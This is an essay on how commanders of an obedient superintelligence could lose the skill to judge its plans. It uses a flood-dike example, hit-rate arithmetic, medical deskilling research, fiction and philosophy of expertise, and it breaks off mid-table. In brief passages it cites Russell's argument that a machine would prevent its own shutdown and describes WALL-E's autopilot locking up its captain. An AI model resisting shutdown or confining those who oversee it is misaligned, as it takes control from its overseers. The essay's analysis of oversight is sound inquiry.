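# Loss of competence among the commanders of an obedient superintelligence

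## The commander's task and what it means to lose the ability to judge

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Most writing about its dangers concerns control, meaning whether it would obey people or pursue its own aims against them. Even if engineers solve that problem completely, the people who give the orders may lose the ability to tell a good order from a bad one.

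In this scenario, a small group of commanders has the authority to direct a superintelligence, which reliably carries out their orders. The commanders could be soldiers, a cabinet or a company's board. After some decades they hand their authority to successors, who later do the same. Throughout, the system does the engineering and economics, drafts the laws and forecasts the harvests, and the commanders get what they order without understanding any of it. People tend to lose skills they don't use, so there is some reason to expect the commanders' skills to fade. If they then give a foolish order, the system will still carry it out.

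Obedience here means that the system carries out its commanders' orders and does not pursue aims of its own against them. This is a strong assumption. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known reason to doubt it in a 2019 magazine article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that a machine with a fixed objective will foresee and prevent any attempt to switch it off, because it cannot reach the objective once it is off. Russell also quotes Alan Turing, who wrote that "even if we could keep the machines in a subservient position", people should still feel greatly humbled. The problem of the commanders' competence arises in the case Turing supposes, where the machines remain subservient.

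Few AI researchers have studied the loss of skill through reliance on AI. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences for the main topics of AI safety. Among roughly 18,000 papers from 2025, they found ten on threats to human cognition or mental health and none on this loss of skill. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, but more than 2,000 papers that year dealt with AI safety of some sort, so the imbalance is probably real.

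To judge an order is to tell, before or after the machine carries it out, whether the order serves what the commander would want if they understood its consequences. Because the standard is the commander's own informed wishes, a cruel commander can be a much better judge of orders than a kind one. Whether commanders want good things is also important, but it is a separate question, and competence is hard enough to analyse by itself.

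### One order, from aim to correction

*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how work there changes with seniority. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified. With experience, they receive a goal and design the approach themselves, and the most senior people decide which problems deserve work at all. A commander who orders a superintelligence to "stop the delta flooding at the lowest cost" has handed over everything below that top level, but still decides what to do and checks the results.

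The flood order has gaps. "Cost" might mean money, in which case the number of years counted matters. It might also include farmland, fishing grounds and the homes of people who would have to move. The commander must know their own aims well enough to say what they mean. Russell argues that people cannot state an objective completely and correctly, and that a machine pursuing the stated objective will not treat anything they left out as a harm. A superintelligence could guess much of what is missing, and would presumably understand that nobody wants a town upstream to drown. But it cannot infer how many fields the commander would give up to spare one village if the commander has never decided.

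The machine returns with three plans. The first builds dikes along every channel. The second digs a relief channel that sends flood peaks into a thinly settled neighboring basin. The third, a more modest plan, leaves part of the delta open to the spring floods and moves the villages there to higher ground. Each plan comes with a thirty-year forecast of cost and flood risk. An earlier commander fixed that period for all public works, and the dikes are the cheapest plan over it.

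Every number in the forecasts is right, but the forecasts leave out the most important fact, which is that the dikes will make the land sink. Floodwater carries silt that helps keep a delta above the sea. Dikes keep out the silt along with the water, so the land behind them slowly sinks, and in this example the sinking becomes ruinous in the fifth decade. A commander who knows a little about rivers will ask what happens to the land, or why the forecast stops at thirty years, and will get an honest answer, but one who has never heard of the silt has no reason to ask. A machine with standing orders to volunteer such facts would have raised the matter, but someone would have had to think of giving those orders, and someone would still have to understand the warning.

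There is evidence that people get more out of present systems when they know what to ask for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people directed Claude on programming work. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. These were software tasks with machines well short of superintelligence. A stronger machine may need less from the person instructing it, but that person would still have to give it an aim.

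The commander also has to understand the answer. Suppose the forecast for the dikes is a 1% chance of a serious flood in any one year. Over thirty years, the chance of at least one is roughly one in four. A commander who hears "one per cent" and thinks "hardly ever" has misunderstood even this simple explanation.

The commander's next task is to notice what is wrong or missing. A careful reader can catch an error by comparing it with something they know, but to catch an omission they have to think of the missing item themselves. Both take time, which is already short. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) were doing six hours of interactive work for every hour by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything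 their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents. Commanders of a superintelligence would presumably do something similar and read summaries, and their checking could then be no better than their ability to notice what a summary leaves out.

The commander then chooses one of the three plans. This takes no skill, so a commander who can no longer do any of the other steps can still do this one. Someone who no longer understands the plans can go on choosing among them for a lifetime and still appear to be fully in charge.

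If ten years pass without a flood, the dikes may be working, or the decade may have been dry. To learn from the result, the commander needs a record of what the machine predicted and some idea of what would have happened under the other plans. Most importantly, the commander needs to know which results have not come in yet. The first clear signs that the land is sinking will appear late in this commander's life or early in a successor's. Correcting the order then means returning to the aim and admitting that "lowest cost" was a bad way to express it.

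These abilities can fade separately. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) raises the worry that people might always delegate the same type of task first, and so lose one narrow skill while the rest stay in use. The paper offers no sure remedy, partly because the system that frees the most attention is often the sensible one to use first. The commanders would probably stop working through long explanations first, since the machine can always supply shorter ones. A commander could lose the ability to follow a long explanation and still be clear about what they want.

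### Measuring the loss

Two numbers describe how well a commander sorts plans. The hit rate is the share of bad plans that the commander rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good plans that the commander rejects. A bad plan is one that would not serve what the commander would want if they understood it. A plan can be bad in this sense without containing any technical mistake, as the dike plan was.

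Suppose that 2% of plans are bad and that the commander rejects 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 plans, 20 are bad, and the commander rejects 49 of the 980 good ones. The hit rate determines how many of the 20 bad plans the commander rejects.

| Hit rate | Bad plans rejected | Bad plans approved | Good plans rejected | All rejections | Share of rejected plans that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
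| 80% | 16 | 4 | 49 | 65 | about 25% |
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 49 | 51 | about 4% |
| 5% | 1 | 19 | 49 | 50 | 2% |

If *b* is the share of plans that are bad, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of rejected plans that are bad is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). A rejection multiplies the odds that a plan is bad by *h*/*f*. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, this ratio is 16 at a hit rate of 80%. If the hit rate falls to 5%, the ratio is 1, and a rejection gives no information about whether a plan is bad. Rejecting 50 of the 1,000 plans at random would also stop one bad plan on average.

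Even the capable commander in the top row is wrong in three rejections out of four, because bad plans are rare. At a hit rate of 80%, the commander rejects 49 good plans to stop 16 bad ones, so the veto is worth having if a bad plan does more than about three times as much harm as the loss of a good one. At a hit rate of 10%, the harm has to be nearly 25 times as great. At 5%, it has to be 49 times as great, and at that ratio the commander would do equally well by rejecting every plan.

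A commander has wholly lost the ability to judge when their approval no longer depends on a plan's merit, so that their hit rate equals their false-alarm rate. This is true whatever value the two rates share. Both are 0% for a commander who approves everything and 50% for one who tosses a coin. A high hit rate alone proves little, because anyone can raise it by rejecting more plans. A commander who has learned to distrust the wrong things, such as long forecasts, may even do worse than chance, rejecting good plans more often than bad ones.

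Meanwhile, the total number of rejections falls only from 65 to 50 in a thousand, so the commander looks about as vigilant as before. The commander also learns little from events. Nobody carries out a rejected plan, so nobody sees that it would have worked, and the bad plans that were approved may take decades to go wrong. Measuring the two rates requires knowing independently which plans were bad, and in this scenario the machine may be the only one left that can find out.

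A single pair of rates can also mislead, because the same person may reject 80% of bad tax plans but only 5% of bad river plans.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and enfeeblement

A commander can reach the bottom row of the table in more than one way. The clearest terms for these come from medicine, where AI now does some of the work on which doctors used to train. *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (Berzin and Topol, 2025), a short article in *The Lancet*, distinguishes three. Deskilling is losing a skill through disuse. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling is adopting the machine's errors or biases, which can push a hit rate below chance.

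*AI In Dental Education* treats never-skilling as a risk of formative training and deskilling as a risk for experienced clinicians. This distinction applies fairly directly to the commanders. The first commanders, who grew up before the machine, have run ministries or firms and seen their own plans fail, so they are at risk of deskilling. Their successors risk never-skilling because they grow up with the machine already doing the work.

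The distinction is not quite so clear, though. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that expertise is uneven within one person's practice, so a doctor with long general experience may meet a condition for which they have no mental model. A first commander who spent thirty years in finance may never have learned anything about rivers. Such a person starts out never-skilled on the flood order but may still feel experienced.

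The distinction matters because the two conditions feel different to the person who has them. Someone who could once follow a budget for silt but now struggles can compare their present ability with their past ability, and can perhaps relearn the skill. Someone who never could has no such comparison, and beginners are poor judges of their own ability. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, describe an earlier study of 157 first-year medical students who examined simulated patients. On each part of the task, between 95% and 98% of the students overestimated how well they had done. Those students had teachers to mark their work, but a third-generation commander might have only the machine and elders who had forgotten the skill themselves.

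Enfeeblement is the decline of abilities and self-reliance across a whole society that leaves its work to machines, as E. M. Forster imagined in a 1909 story. Commanders can lose their judgement without enfeeblement. Many people outside the ruling group might still understand rivers, and the commanders could ask them if they knew they needed to. If the rest of society is enfeebled too, the commanders have nobody to ask. It is uncertain how fast any of these losses would happen, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence for deskilling by AI as thin and contested.

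### How far people already delegate

No one commands a superintelligence today, but some people already hand a good part of demanding work to AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's AI research AI performs. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, published by KSL, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, on a scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. The figure had been around 1% about half a year earlier. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research, and worked fully autonomously on none of what the company measured.

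People still set the aims there and take part throughout, and most of them learned the work before the machine could do it, so they are in the same position as the first commanders. Some employees at Anthropic already worry about losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code.

About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time that month. According to KSL, a screening step checks each action before they take it, and it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. No human staff could read a billion decisions a month. The number of blocks, like the commander's fifty vetoes, doesn't give the hit rate or the false-alarm rate.

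Wilmers and colleagues also report that managers at the company have begun to weigh autonomy and judgement more heavily in hiring, relative to technical knowledge of a field. Over the same period, junior technical posts made up a smaller share of its hiring. If people acquire judgement by doing junior work, the company will need another way to train the people it wants.

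## Fictional societies that forgot how their machines worked

For more than a century, writers have imagined what happens when people stop learning the work their machines do. Each of the four works below describes how the knowledge disappears, why hardly anyone notices, and whether anyone can get it back. None quite matches the commanders' situation, since an obedient superintelligence may never break down or defy the people in charge. But they separate several causes of lost competence that people tend to lump together when they discuss dependence on machines in general.

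### Forster's Machine

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), people live alone in small underground rooms. They press buttons for food, music and baths, and spend their days exchanging ideas over a kind of video telephone. They have a book of instructions that lists which button to press in any situation, and a Central Committee is nominally in charge.

In Forster's "The Machine Stops", the designers of the Machine had died and left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only a portion of them. People served the Machine "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". The better a man knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's, until nobody understood the whole Machine.

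The written record was complete, and the workers were getting better at their jobs. The same thing could happen to commanders who govern as a body. Suppose the council member who looks after rivers knows that dikes keep silt off the land, and the member who looks after public finance knows that forecasts for public works stop at thirty years. Both are competent, but only someone who knew both facts would see what was wrong with the dike plan.

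Forster's people also give up their means of checking what they are told. The Central Committee abolishes respirators, without which nobody can visit the surface, and hardly anyone objects. People who lecture about the sea find their lectures just as stimulating when compiled from other lectures. One celebrated speaker tells his audience to prefer tenth-hand ideas to their own observations.

The Machine's first faults are small. Vashti, a lecturer on music, hears gasping sighs in her symphonies and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to fix them shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but it accepts complaints only through the committee she is talking to. That committee also refuses to tell her whether others have complained. This refusal may do the most harm, because people with the same fault cannot find out that they share it. One of Vashti's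 friends hears a jarring noise and doesn't know whether it comes from the wall or from inside their own head.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", people eventually stop resenting the unrepaired faults. Vashti comes to hear the sigh in her music as part of the melody, and others get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. They judge the Machine by what they are used to, so their standards fall as it deteriorates. Then beds all over the world fail to appear when summoned. The committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, but nobody can mend it. Officials ask the people of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works.

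Vashti's son Kuno believes that people have lost their sense of space, and he recovers his own by walking up and down the railway platform outside his room until "near" means a place he can reach quickly on foot. He trains his arms, climbs an old ventilation shaft and sees the surface. Years later he recognises the signs that the Machine is stopping, but he cannot repair it and his mother laughs at him. His society also selects against people like him. It kills unusually strong infants at birth, and the Committee refuses him permission to become a father. The hope Forster leaves lies with the exiles on the surface, who already live without the Machine.

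### Asimov's calculators and priests

Forster's people get a warning, though too late. The society in Asimov's 1958 short story *The Feeling of Power* gets none, because its computers keep giving right answers. People there no longer know how to multiply by hand, so a lowly technician named Aub astonishes a general and a congressman by working out 17 × 23 on paper. The congressman confirms the answer, 391, on his pocket computer because he has no other way to check it. Computers have long designed other computers, and the president doubts that anyone can know how one works.

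Aub has recovered a procedure for multiplication without understanding why it works. When he multiplies 17 by 23, he knows that seven times three is twenty-one because it always is on the computer. He then multiplies the 1 of 17 by 3 and writes the result under the 2 of 21, but he cannot explain why it goes there when the congressman asks. The 1 stands for ten, so the product is thirty and belongs in the tens column. Without knowing this, Aub would probably struggle to adapt the procedure to a new kind of problem.

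Still, the recovery is quick. Aub learned by rebuilding ancient computers as a hobby and imitating what they did. The congressman picks up the method in a week, and a senior programmer learns division within a month. But arithmetic is unusually easy to recover, because the old machines were simple enough for a person to follow and a modern computer could check each attempt within seconds. Someone trying to relearn how to judge flood plans might have to wait decades for some of the results.

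The general who runs the research project never learns pencil-and-paper arithmetic, and says so. He wants manned missiles steered by it, partly because he considers a man more dispensable than a computer. The plan is callous, and it also looks bad by his own standards, because the senior programmer takes five minutes to divide 27 by 13 to six decimal places, and a pilot working at that speed could hardly dodge anything. The general had looked at his watch while Aub multiplied, so he had evidence of how slow the arithmetic was. Asimov doesn't reveal whether the missiles work, but the general's judgement has plainly improved little now that other people can do arithmetic again.

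In Asimov's *Foundation*, the machines still have human attendants, but the attendants have lost the theory behind them. The linked stories, first published in magazines from 1942, follow the decay of a galactic empire and the rise of the Foundation, a colony of scientists at its edge. On one imperial planet, a hereditary guild of "tech-men" looks after the nuclear power stations. A trader from the Foundation asks a senior tech-man whether he could repair a generator if someone destroyed a vital part. The man insists that the generators never break down, and when the trader presses him, he throws the trader out. If the generators really have run for generations without a failure, nobody in the guild has had occasion to learn repair, which is a case of never-skilling among people who work beside the machines every day.

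Elsewhere in the stories, the ignorance is deliberate. The Foundation supplies nuclear power to its neighbours through priests, whom it trains to run the plants by rote and to believe in the ritual. One priest travels to study a radioactive cancer treatment that he knows only as the Holy Food. The treatment presumably works, so neither he nor his patients have much reason to doubt the ritual. The Foundation's mayor counts on the priests' ignorance. He thinks mastering the theory takes lifetimes of training, and the Foundation keeps the best students for itself. The commanders of a superintelligence might also have people around them who benefit from their ignorance, such as an official whose influence depends on being the only one who reads the machine's full explanations.

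Knowledge survives in these stories because one community keeps using the theory. The Foundation's planet has almost no metal, so its engineers had to invent generators the size of a walnut, which the Empire's engineers had never managed. The Empire responds to a meltdown by considering limits on nuclear power, and the mayor complains that nobody proposes training new technicians. Commanders of an obedient superintelligence would not feel the pressure that kept the Foundation's engineers learning, because the machine would design the small generators for them.

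### An order from the dead

The captain in the 2008 film *WALL-E* is much closer to a commander. The passengers on his luxury ship are descendants of people who left a polluted Earth centuries earlier, and they rely on the ship's automated systems for everything. He leaves most of the ship's operations to an autopilot called Auto.

In the film WALL-E, the head of the company that runs the ship concluded in 2110 that nobody could live on Earth again, and secretly ordered the autopilots to take control and never return. Almost seven hundred years later, a robot brings the captain a living plant from Earth, and he decides to take the ship home. Auto, the ship's autopilot, calls the plant irrelevant and locks him in his quarters. Auto has no aims of its own. It disobeys the captain because it is still following an order from a superior who died centuries ago and can't revise it. The order may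 have been defensible in 2110, but it became a bad one as Earth recovered.

The captain doesn't know that this order exists, and life on board is comfortable enough that he has no reason to wonder. When he commands Auto to reveal what it is hiding, Auto plays him the message. The thirty-year limit on forecasts in the flood example is a milder version of the same problem, because an earlier commander set it and nobody now thinks to question it. Whoever sets up an obedient superintelligence will have to decide whether living commanders can cancel their predecessors' orders, and whether the machine must tell them which orders are still in force.

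The captain's own education begins when he asks the ship's computer to analyse a clump of dirt, and one of the words in the answer is "earth". He asks for a definition of Earth, which mentions the sea, so he asks about the sea, and by that night he is asking about farms and dancing. Each answer gives him something to ask about next, and in this respect the computer teaches him fairly well. However, he also comes away thinking that farmers grew pizza, and none of the definitions corrects him.

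More importantly, he learns that the computer's pictures of the planet are centuries out of date when he watches a robot's recording and sees no blue sky or grass. He can tell only because he has the recording to compare them with. He decides to go back anyway, and eventually gets out of his chair and switches Auto off by hand.

### How much the stories prove

A story can show that a mechanism is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Forster could make the beds fail whenever the plot needed it. Similar plots aren't independent evidence either, because writers draw on the same sources. Asimov recalled that he got his idea while thinking about the Roman Empire, and that he had read Gibbon's history of its decline twice. His fictional Empire resembles Rome because he modelled it on Rome. In *Isaac Asimov's FOUNDATION Novels*, the critic Charles Elkins called the use of past history as a guide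 to the future "a dubious assumption at best".

Fiction probably also exaggerates the chance of recovery. The plots depend on Kuno, Aub and the captain, who are all curious in societies that give them little reason to be. A society in which nobody noticed anything would be hard to write a story about, but it may be more likely.

### Russell's argument about enfeeblement

Stuart Russell draws on Forster and *WALL-E* in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* to argue that even machines that serve people well could enfeeble them. Until now, he reasons, civilisation has continued only because each generation taught the next. He estimates that about a hundred billion people have spent something like a trillion person-years on learning and teaching. This was necessary because written knowledge had no effect until someone learned it. Once machines can both hold the knowledge and act on it, the practical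 reason for teaching people disappears, and Russell thinks the loss would be very hard to reverse.

Russell accepts that a well-designed machine might understand that people value their own competence and refuse to do everything for them, but he suspects that people would not listen. To any one person, years of hard study look pointless when a machine already has the skill, and if everyone reasons this way, humanity loses its autonomy. This worry is more serious with an obedient machine, because its commanders can order it to go on helping.

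In another respect the argument is weaker for commanders than for the public. If an ordinary person never studies rivers, the nation's flood defences barely suffer. A commander's ignorance can ruin the commander's own plans, so a small ruling group has more to gain from study. They may not realise this, though, because they seldom find out how their ignorance has harmed them.

In the interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell describes scientific curiosity as a product of thousands of years of culture rather than something natural. He points out that in Forster's story the Machine looks after everyone and nobody has a useful job. He thinks people need to work out what kind of culture produces adults who keep their curiosity and autonomy. If he is right, a society that has stopped cultivating curiosity can't count on producing someone like Kuno.

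### Breakdown and bad orders

Forster's Machine destroys its society by stopping. A superintelligence might never stop, since it could maintain itself and build its own replacements. In that case, people's inability to repair it would do no harm. But its commanders could still give bad orders, and it would carry them out very well.

The two dangers call for different preparations. To survive a breakdown, a society needs people who can grow food and run a power station without the machine. Those people could have stopped the dike plan only if they also understood deltas and the commanders listened to them. Someone who judges plans well may not know how to restart a generator.

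A breakdown is also much easier to notice than a bad order. When the beds fail to appear, everyone knows that night. If the land behind the dikes sank because of an order, the cause would be much harder to trace. The people who live there may blame the sea and may never think to ask the machine about the dikes. The collapse of Forster's Machine at least ends people's dependence on it, whereas commanders with a machine that never fails could go on giving bad orders for centuries.

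The system could still break down. A war could disable it, or the commanders could do so themselves, for instance by shutting data centres to save money without understanding what depended on them. But the more reliable the machine is, the more of the remaining danger comes from the orders the commanders give it. To avoid giving bad orders, they would have to judge plans they could never have drawn up themselves.

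## Whether a person can judge work they could not do

People often judge work they could not do, as when patients choose surgeons or voters judge finance ministers. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how well anyone can do this. The commanders of a superintelligence would be in the patient's position on almost every subject at once.

### Telling a doctor from a pretender

The classic argument that people can't judge work they could not do comes from Plato's *Charmides*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. In it, Socrates and Critias try to define temperance, a Greek virtue close to good sense. Critias proposes that it is a "science of science" (in W. R. M. Lamb's 1927 translation), meaning knowing what knowledge is and telling it apart from ignorance.

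It is easy to see why a ruler would want this. Such a ruler would know what they knew and what they didn't, and could see the same in other people. They would attempt only what they understood and hand everything else to those who knew how to do it. Socrates agrees at first that a household or a state under such a person would run without error. He then takes the idea apart:

1. A science of science can establish only that someone has knowledge. It can't establish what the knowledge is about, because people know health through medicine and building through the builder's art.
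2. Medicine differs from other sciences in its subject, which is health and disease.
3. To test a doctor, an examiner must therefore look at what the doctor says and does about health and disease, and find out whether the words are true and the treatment right.
4. Nobody can do that without knowing medicine.
5. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender, and craftsmen in general can recognise only others of their own craft.

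*Errata*, a corrected page from a book on the dialogue, suggests a possible joke at Critias's expense. Earlier that day, Critias had passed Socrates off as a doctor, thinking he was playing a trick. If the argument is right, he couldn't have known whether his claim was false.

Critias accepts the fourth step at once, but he probably shouldn't. Socrates considers what the doctor says and does, but not what happens to the patient. Someone who knows no medicine can see that a broken arm has mended, and after seeing enough arms mend, they have some reason to trust the person who set them. The step is more convincing when a treatment works slowly or the illness might have passed anyway.

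Socrates' argument also concerns someone who knows only what knowledge is. He allows that this knowledge might help a person who has also learned a subject to examine others in it more reliably. If so, general training in logic and evidence would improve the judgment of a commander who already knew something about rivers, but it would do little for one who knew nothing about them.

The same reasoning seems to rule out knowing one's own ignorance. Rasmussen points out in a doctoral thesis that this appears to contradict Plato's *Apology*, where Socrates has that knowledge and everyone else ought to seek it. The conflict may be smaller for commanders, who can know that they have never studied rivers just by remembering their own education, but must know something about rivers to recognize that they are missing a fact about silt. Knowing that they never studied the subject can still prompt them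 to ask for help, though they won't know from that alone what to ask.

The commanders of an obedient superintelligence don't need to check whether it is a real expert, because it does know medicine and everything else. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) separates recognising an expert from telling whether that expert's belief on a particular question is well founded. It treats both as questions about the expert. A commander must also ask whether a plan is what they would want, and the forecasts for the dikes didn't settle that, though every number in them was accurate. Socrates makes a similar point near the end of the dialogue, when he argues that the other sciences do people no good without knowledge of good and evil.

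### Knowing how to give an order

Aristotle imagined something like the obedient machine. In the *Politics* (Benjamin Jowett's translation), he remarks that if shuttles wove by themselves and every tool did its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", masters would need no slaves. Aristotle defended slavery, and in that context he says that a master need only know how to order the work that the slave must know how to do. He thinks so little of this skill that he sees nothing odd in rich men leaving it to a steward while they spend their time on philosophy or politics.

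Aristotle is mostly right that the master of a household need only know how to give orders. The master has eaten thousands of dinners, so he can order one without being able to cook. He finds out the same evening whether the order was good, and can give a slightly better one the next day. A commander may order flood protection only once in a lifetime. For that commander, knowing how to order is the difficult part, and Aristotle doesn't explain where that knowledge comes from. He also describes masters who leave the management of their slaves to a steward. If commanders similarly asked the machine to decide which orders to give, they would give up the one skill Aristotle expected of a master.

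Aristotle holds that people who govern free citizens must learn to rule by obeying, as a general learns by serving under another general and by commanding a company and a regiment. He quotes with approval the saying that nobody can be a good commander without having learned to obey. He exempts the master of slaves from this requirement.

The commanders give their orders to a tool that doesn't tire or take offence, so they could do without much of what a young officer learns about handling subordinates. But their orders still affect people. An officer who has waited in the rain for supplies that headquarters forgot to send has learned how a sensible-looking order can fail the people it affects, and that lesson would probably still be useful to the commanders. Aristotle offers little evidence beyond the military comparison for his claim that people learn to rule by being ruled, and plenty of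 bad generals have risen through the ranks. If he is even partly right, though, the machine has taken over the junior posts in which the commanders could have learned.

### Judging by results

Aristotle gives a better answer to Plato when he discusses whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and hold them to account. He states the objection much as Socrates would, saying that only a physician can judge whether another physician has treated a patient correctly, and so only experts should judge experts.

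One of his replies is that the word "physician" covers educated people who have studied medicine as well as those who practise it, and that people consider both able to judge. On this view, a judge of doctors must know medicine but need not be able to treat anyone. An intelligent customer, meaning an organisation that knows enough to oversee work it buys from others, would need people who have studied the work, even if they could not do it themselves.

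Aristotle also thinks that many people together may judge as well as the experts, because each understands a different part. He limits this to people who are not "utterly degraded", and admits that it may not apply to every group. The argument offers little to a small ruling group whose members have all had the same upbringing, because if none of them has heard of silt, adding more people with that upbringing won't help.

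His third reply is that users judge some products better than the makers do. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

These users need very different amounts of skill. The guest only has to taste the food, but the pilot has spent years learning to steer. Elsewhere Aristotle compares the ruler to a flute-player and the subject to a flute-maker. That comparison favours the commanders only if they are skilled users, and a commander who has never run anything is more like someone who owns a flute but can't play it.

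The user's advantage also depends on how quickly problems appear, because slow effects are much harder to judge. A householder notices a smoking chimney on the first cold evening, knows what to blame, and can pay someone to rebuild it. The dikes in the flood example, however, would keep the fields dry for decades, and most farmers behind them would call them excellent while the land sank.

Other effects stay hidden from the people they harm. Water from a lead pipe can taste good, and someone who has drunk it every day for twenty years has no advantage over a chemist who has never touched it in judging whether it is safe. If the effect is irreversible, even a prompt and accurate judgement comes too late. Suppose a commander stocks a lake with a foreign fish to clear the weeds, and the fish then eats the young of every other species. The fishermen notice within two summers, but nobody can remove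 the fish.

A visible result may also show that someone can do a job without showing that the job was needed. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) points out that when a mechanic replaces a car's brake pads, pads that work are good evidence that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Much of government is maintenance of this kind, and a year without an epidemic doesn't show whether the precautions against one were necessary.

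In Aristotle's examples, the person who judges the work also uses it, but the commanders judge dikes they don't live behind. The people who live behind them may notice water in their cellars years before anyone in the capital hears of it. Their knowledge helps the commanders only if someone collects it and the commanders pay attention.

### Rulers who knew less than their officials

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described this dependence in the state. He argued that a political master faces trained officials as a dilettante faces experts, whether the master is a parliament, an elected president or a king. He thought an absolute monarch was in one sense the weakest master, because he relied on his officials for information, whereas a constitutional king could also learn from public criticism of them.

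Weber's officials exploit their advantage. They keep what they know secret where they can. The Persian shah's treasury officials even used a secret script. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante.

Rulers tried several ways to keep control over their expert officials. They set up standing councils in which experts submitted papers on each question, other members gave reasoned votes, and the ruler accepted or rejected the outcome. This let the ruler use one expert to check another. Frederick William I of Prussia rarely attended his ministers' meetings. He had them write to him instead, consulted a few personal advisers, and wrote his decisions in the margins. Weber likened this kind of private cabinet to a fortress in which the ruler took refuge from expert knowledge. Monarchs could also replace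 an awkward official with one of the many people waiting for promotion.

Outside the palace, parliaments tried to investigate with experts of their own. Weber thought only private businesses knew more about their own fields than officials did, because a businessman's errors could ruin him, while an official did not suffer directly from a wrong statistic. He thought nobody could say in general how well the councils succeeded.

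An obedient superintelligence would have no career to protect and would disclose its records if its commanders told it to, so it would lack the motive behind most of what Weber described. Several of the remedies would also be lost. Commanders with a single adviser can't set experts against one another, and there may be no equally able candidate to replace it. Business people would no longer understand their trades better than the adviser does, though they might still know best what they stand to lose. The commanders could still write their decisions in the margins of documents, but they could write "approved" beside a paragraph without understanding it.

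Frederick's officials blocked a reform, but their habit of ignoring an amateur must sometimes have stopped a foolish decree too. An obedient machine would carry out the foolish decrees along with the reforms, so this accidental protection would be lost.

### Evidence about an expert

Modern philosophers have taken up Socrates's question in a more hopeful way. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He was responding to John Hardwig, who had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

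- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by others who can rate them, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records.

Levy accepts that people use this evidence, often sensibly, but he objects that using it in depth takes expertise the novice lacks. People who already trust reliable universities and journals can extend that trust to a new expert whom those institutions endorse, but people who trust unreliable institutions end up with the wrong expert by the same method. Levy's main examples are long public disputes, such as those over climate change, in which well-funded people have worked hard to look like experts. He grants that simple checks settle easier cases, which is partly why those cases don't become long disputes.

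The commanders have one adviser that knows far more than anyone else, and they need to decide how far to rely on it, rather than choose between two rivals. Only some of Goldman's evidence helps with this.

Credentials soon stop helping commanders judge the machine. While people could still check its answers, engineers could test it, and the first commanders might have known those engineers personally. The commanders' grandchildren would inherit an old certificate, and by then perhaps only the machine could test itself. They would be extending trust, in Levy's sense, from dead engineers to the machine.

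Evidence about interests is less useful than it first appears. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Levy replies that both sides in a dispute tend to accuse each other of such bias, and that it takes knowledge of the field to see whose interests distort the results. The scenario assumes that the machine is obedient, but the commanders have not established this themselves. They also still have their own bias. Aristotle observed that most people are bad judges in their own case, and commanders who badly want cheap dikes can ask for the cheapest dikes and get an unbiased answer to that question.

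Goldman separates esoteric statements, which a novice cannot check, from exoteric ones, which a novice may be able to check. He suggests that a novice who can't follow the esoteric parts of a debate may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other cannot, and may infer that the first knows more. Levy doubts this, because a well-prepared debater can outperform a real expert.

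The commanders could order the machine to argue both for and against a plan. Both sides would have the same knowledge, so a better performance by one wouldn't show that it had more expertise. The exercise could still be very useful, because the commanders might learn from the case against the plan about a problem they would never have thought of, such as silt. People can also spot some flaws without expertise. For example, they can see that a forecast stops at thirty years and ask what happens after that.

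### Whether a copy counts as a second opinion

When the commanders are unsure, they might ask a second copy of the machine. Goldman's treatment of agreement among experts shows when this would help. When an adviser X endorses a plan, the odds that it is good, judged by the commander's informed wishes, rise by this factor:

P(X endorses | good) / P(X endorses | bad)

If a second adviser Y then endorses it as well, the odds rise by a further factor:

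P(Y endorses | X endorses, good) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, bad)

Suppose X endorses 95% of good plans and 5% of bad ones, so the first factor is 95/5, or 19. X might endorse a bad plan by misjudging a wish that the commander never stated. The second factor depends on how Y reaches an opinion. The table gives invented figures for four advisers, all assuming that X has endorsed the plan.

| Second adviser | Endorses if the plan is good | Endorses if the plan is bad | Further factor |
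|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy with the same instructions | 100% | 100% | 1 |
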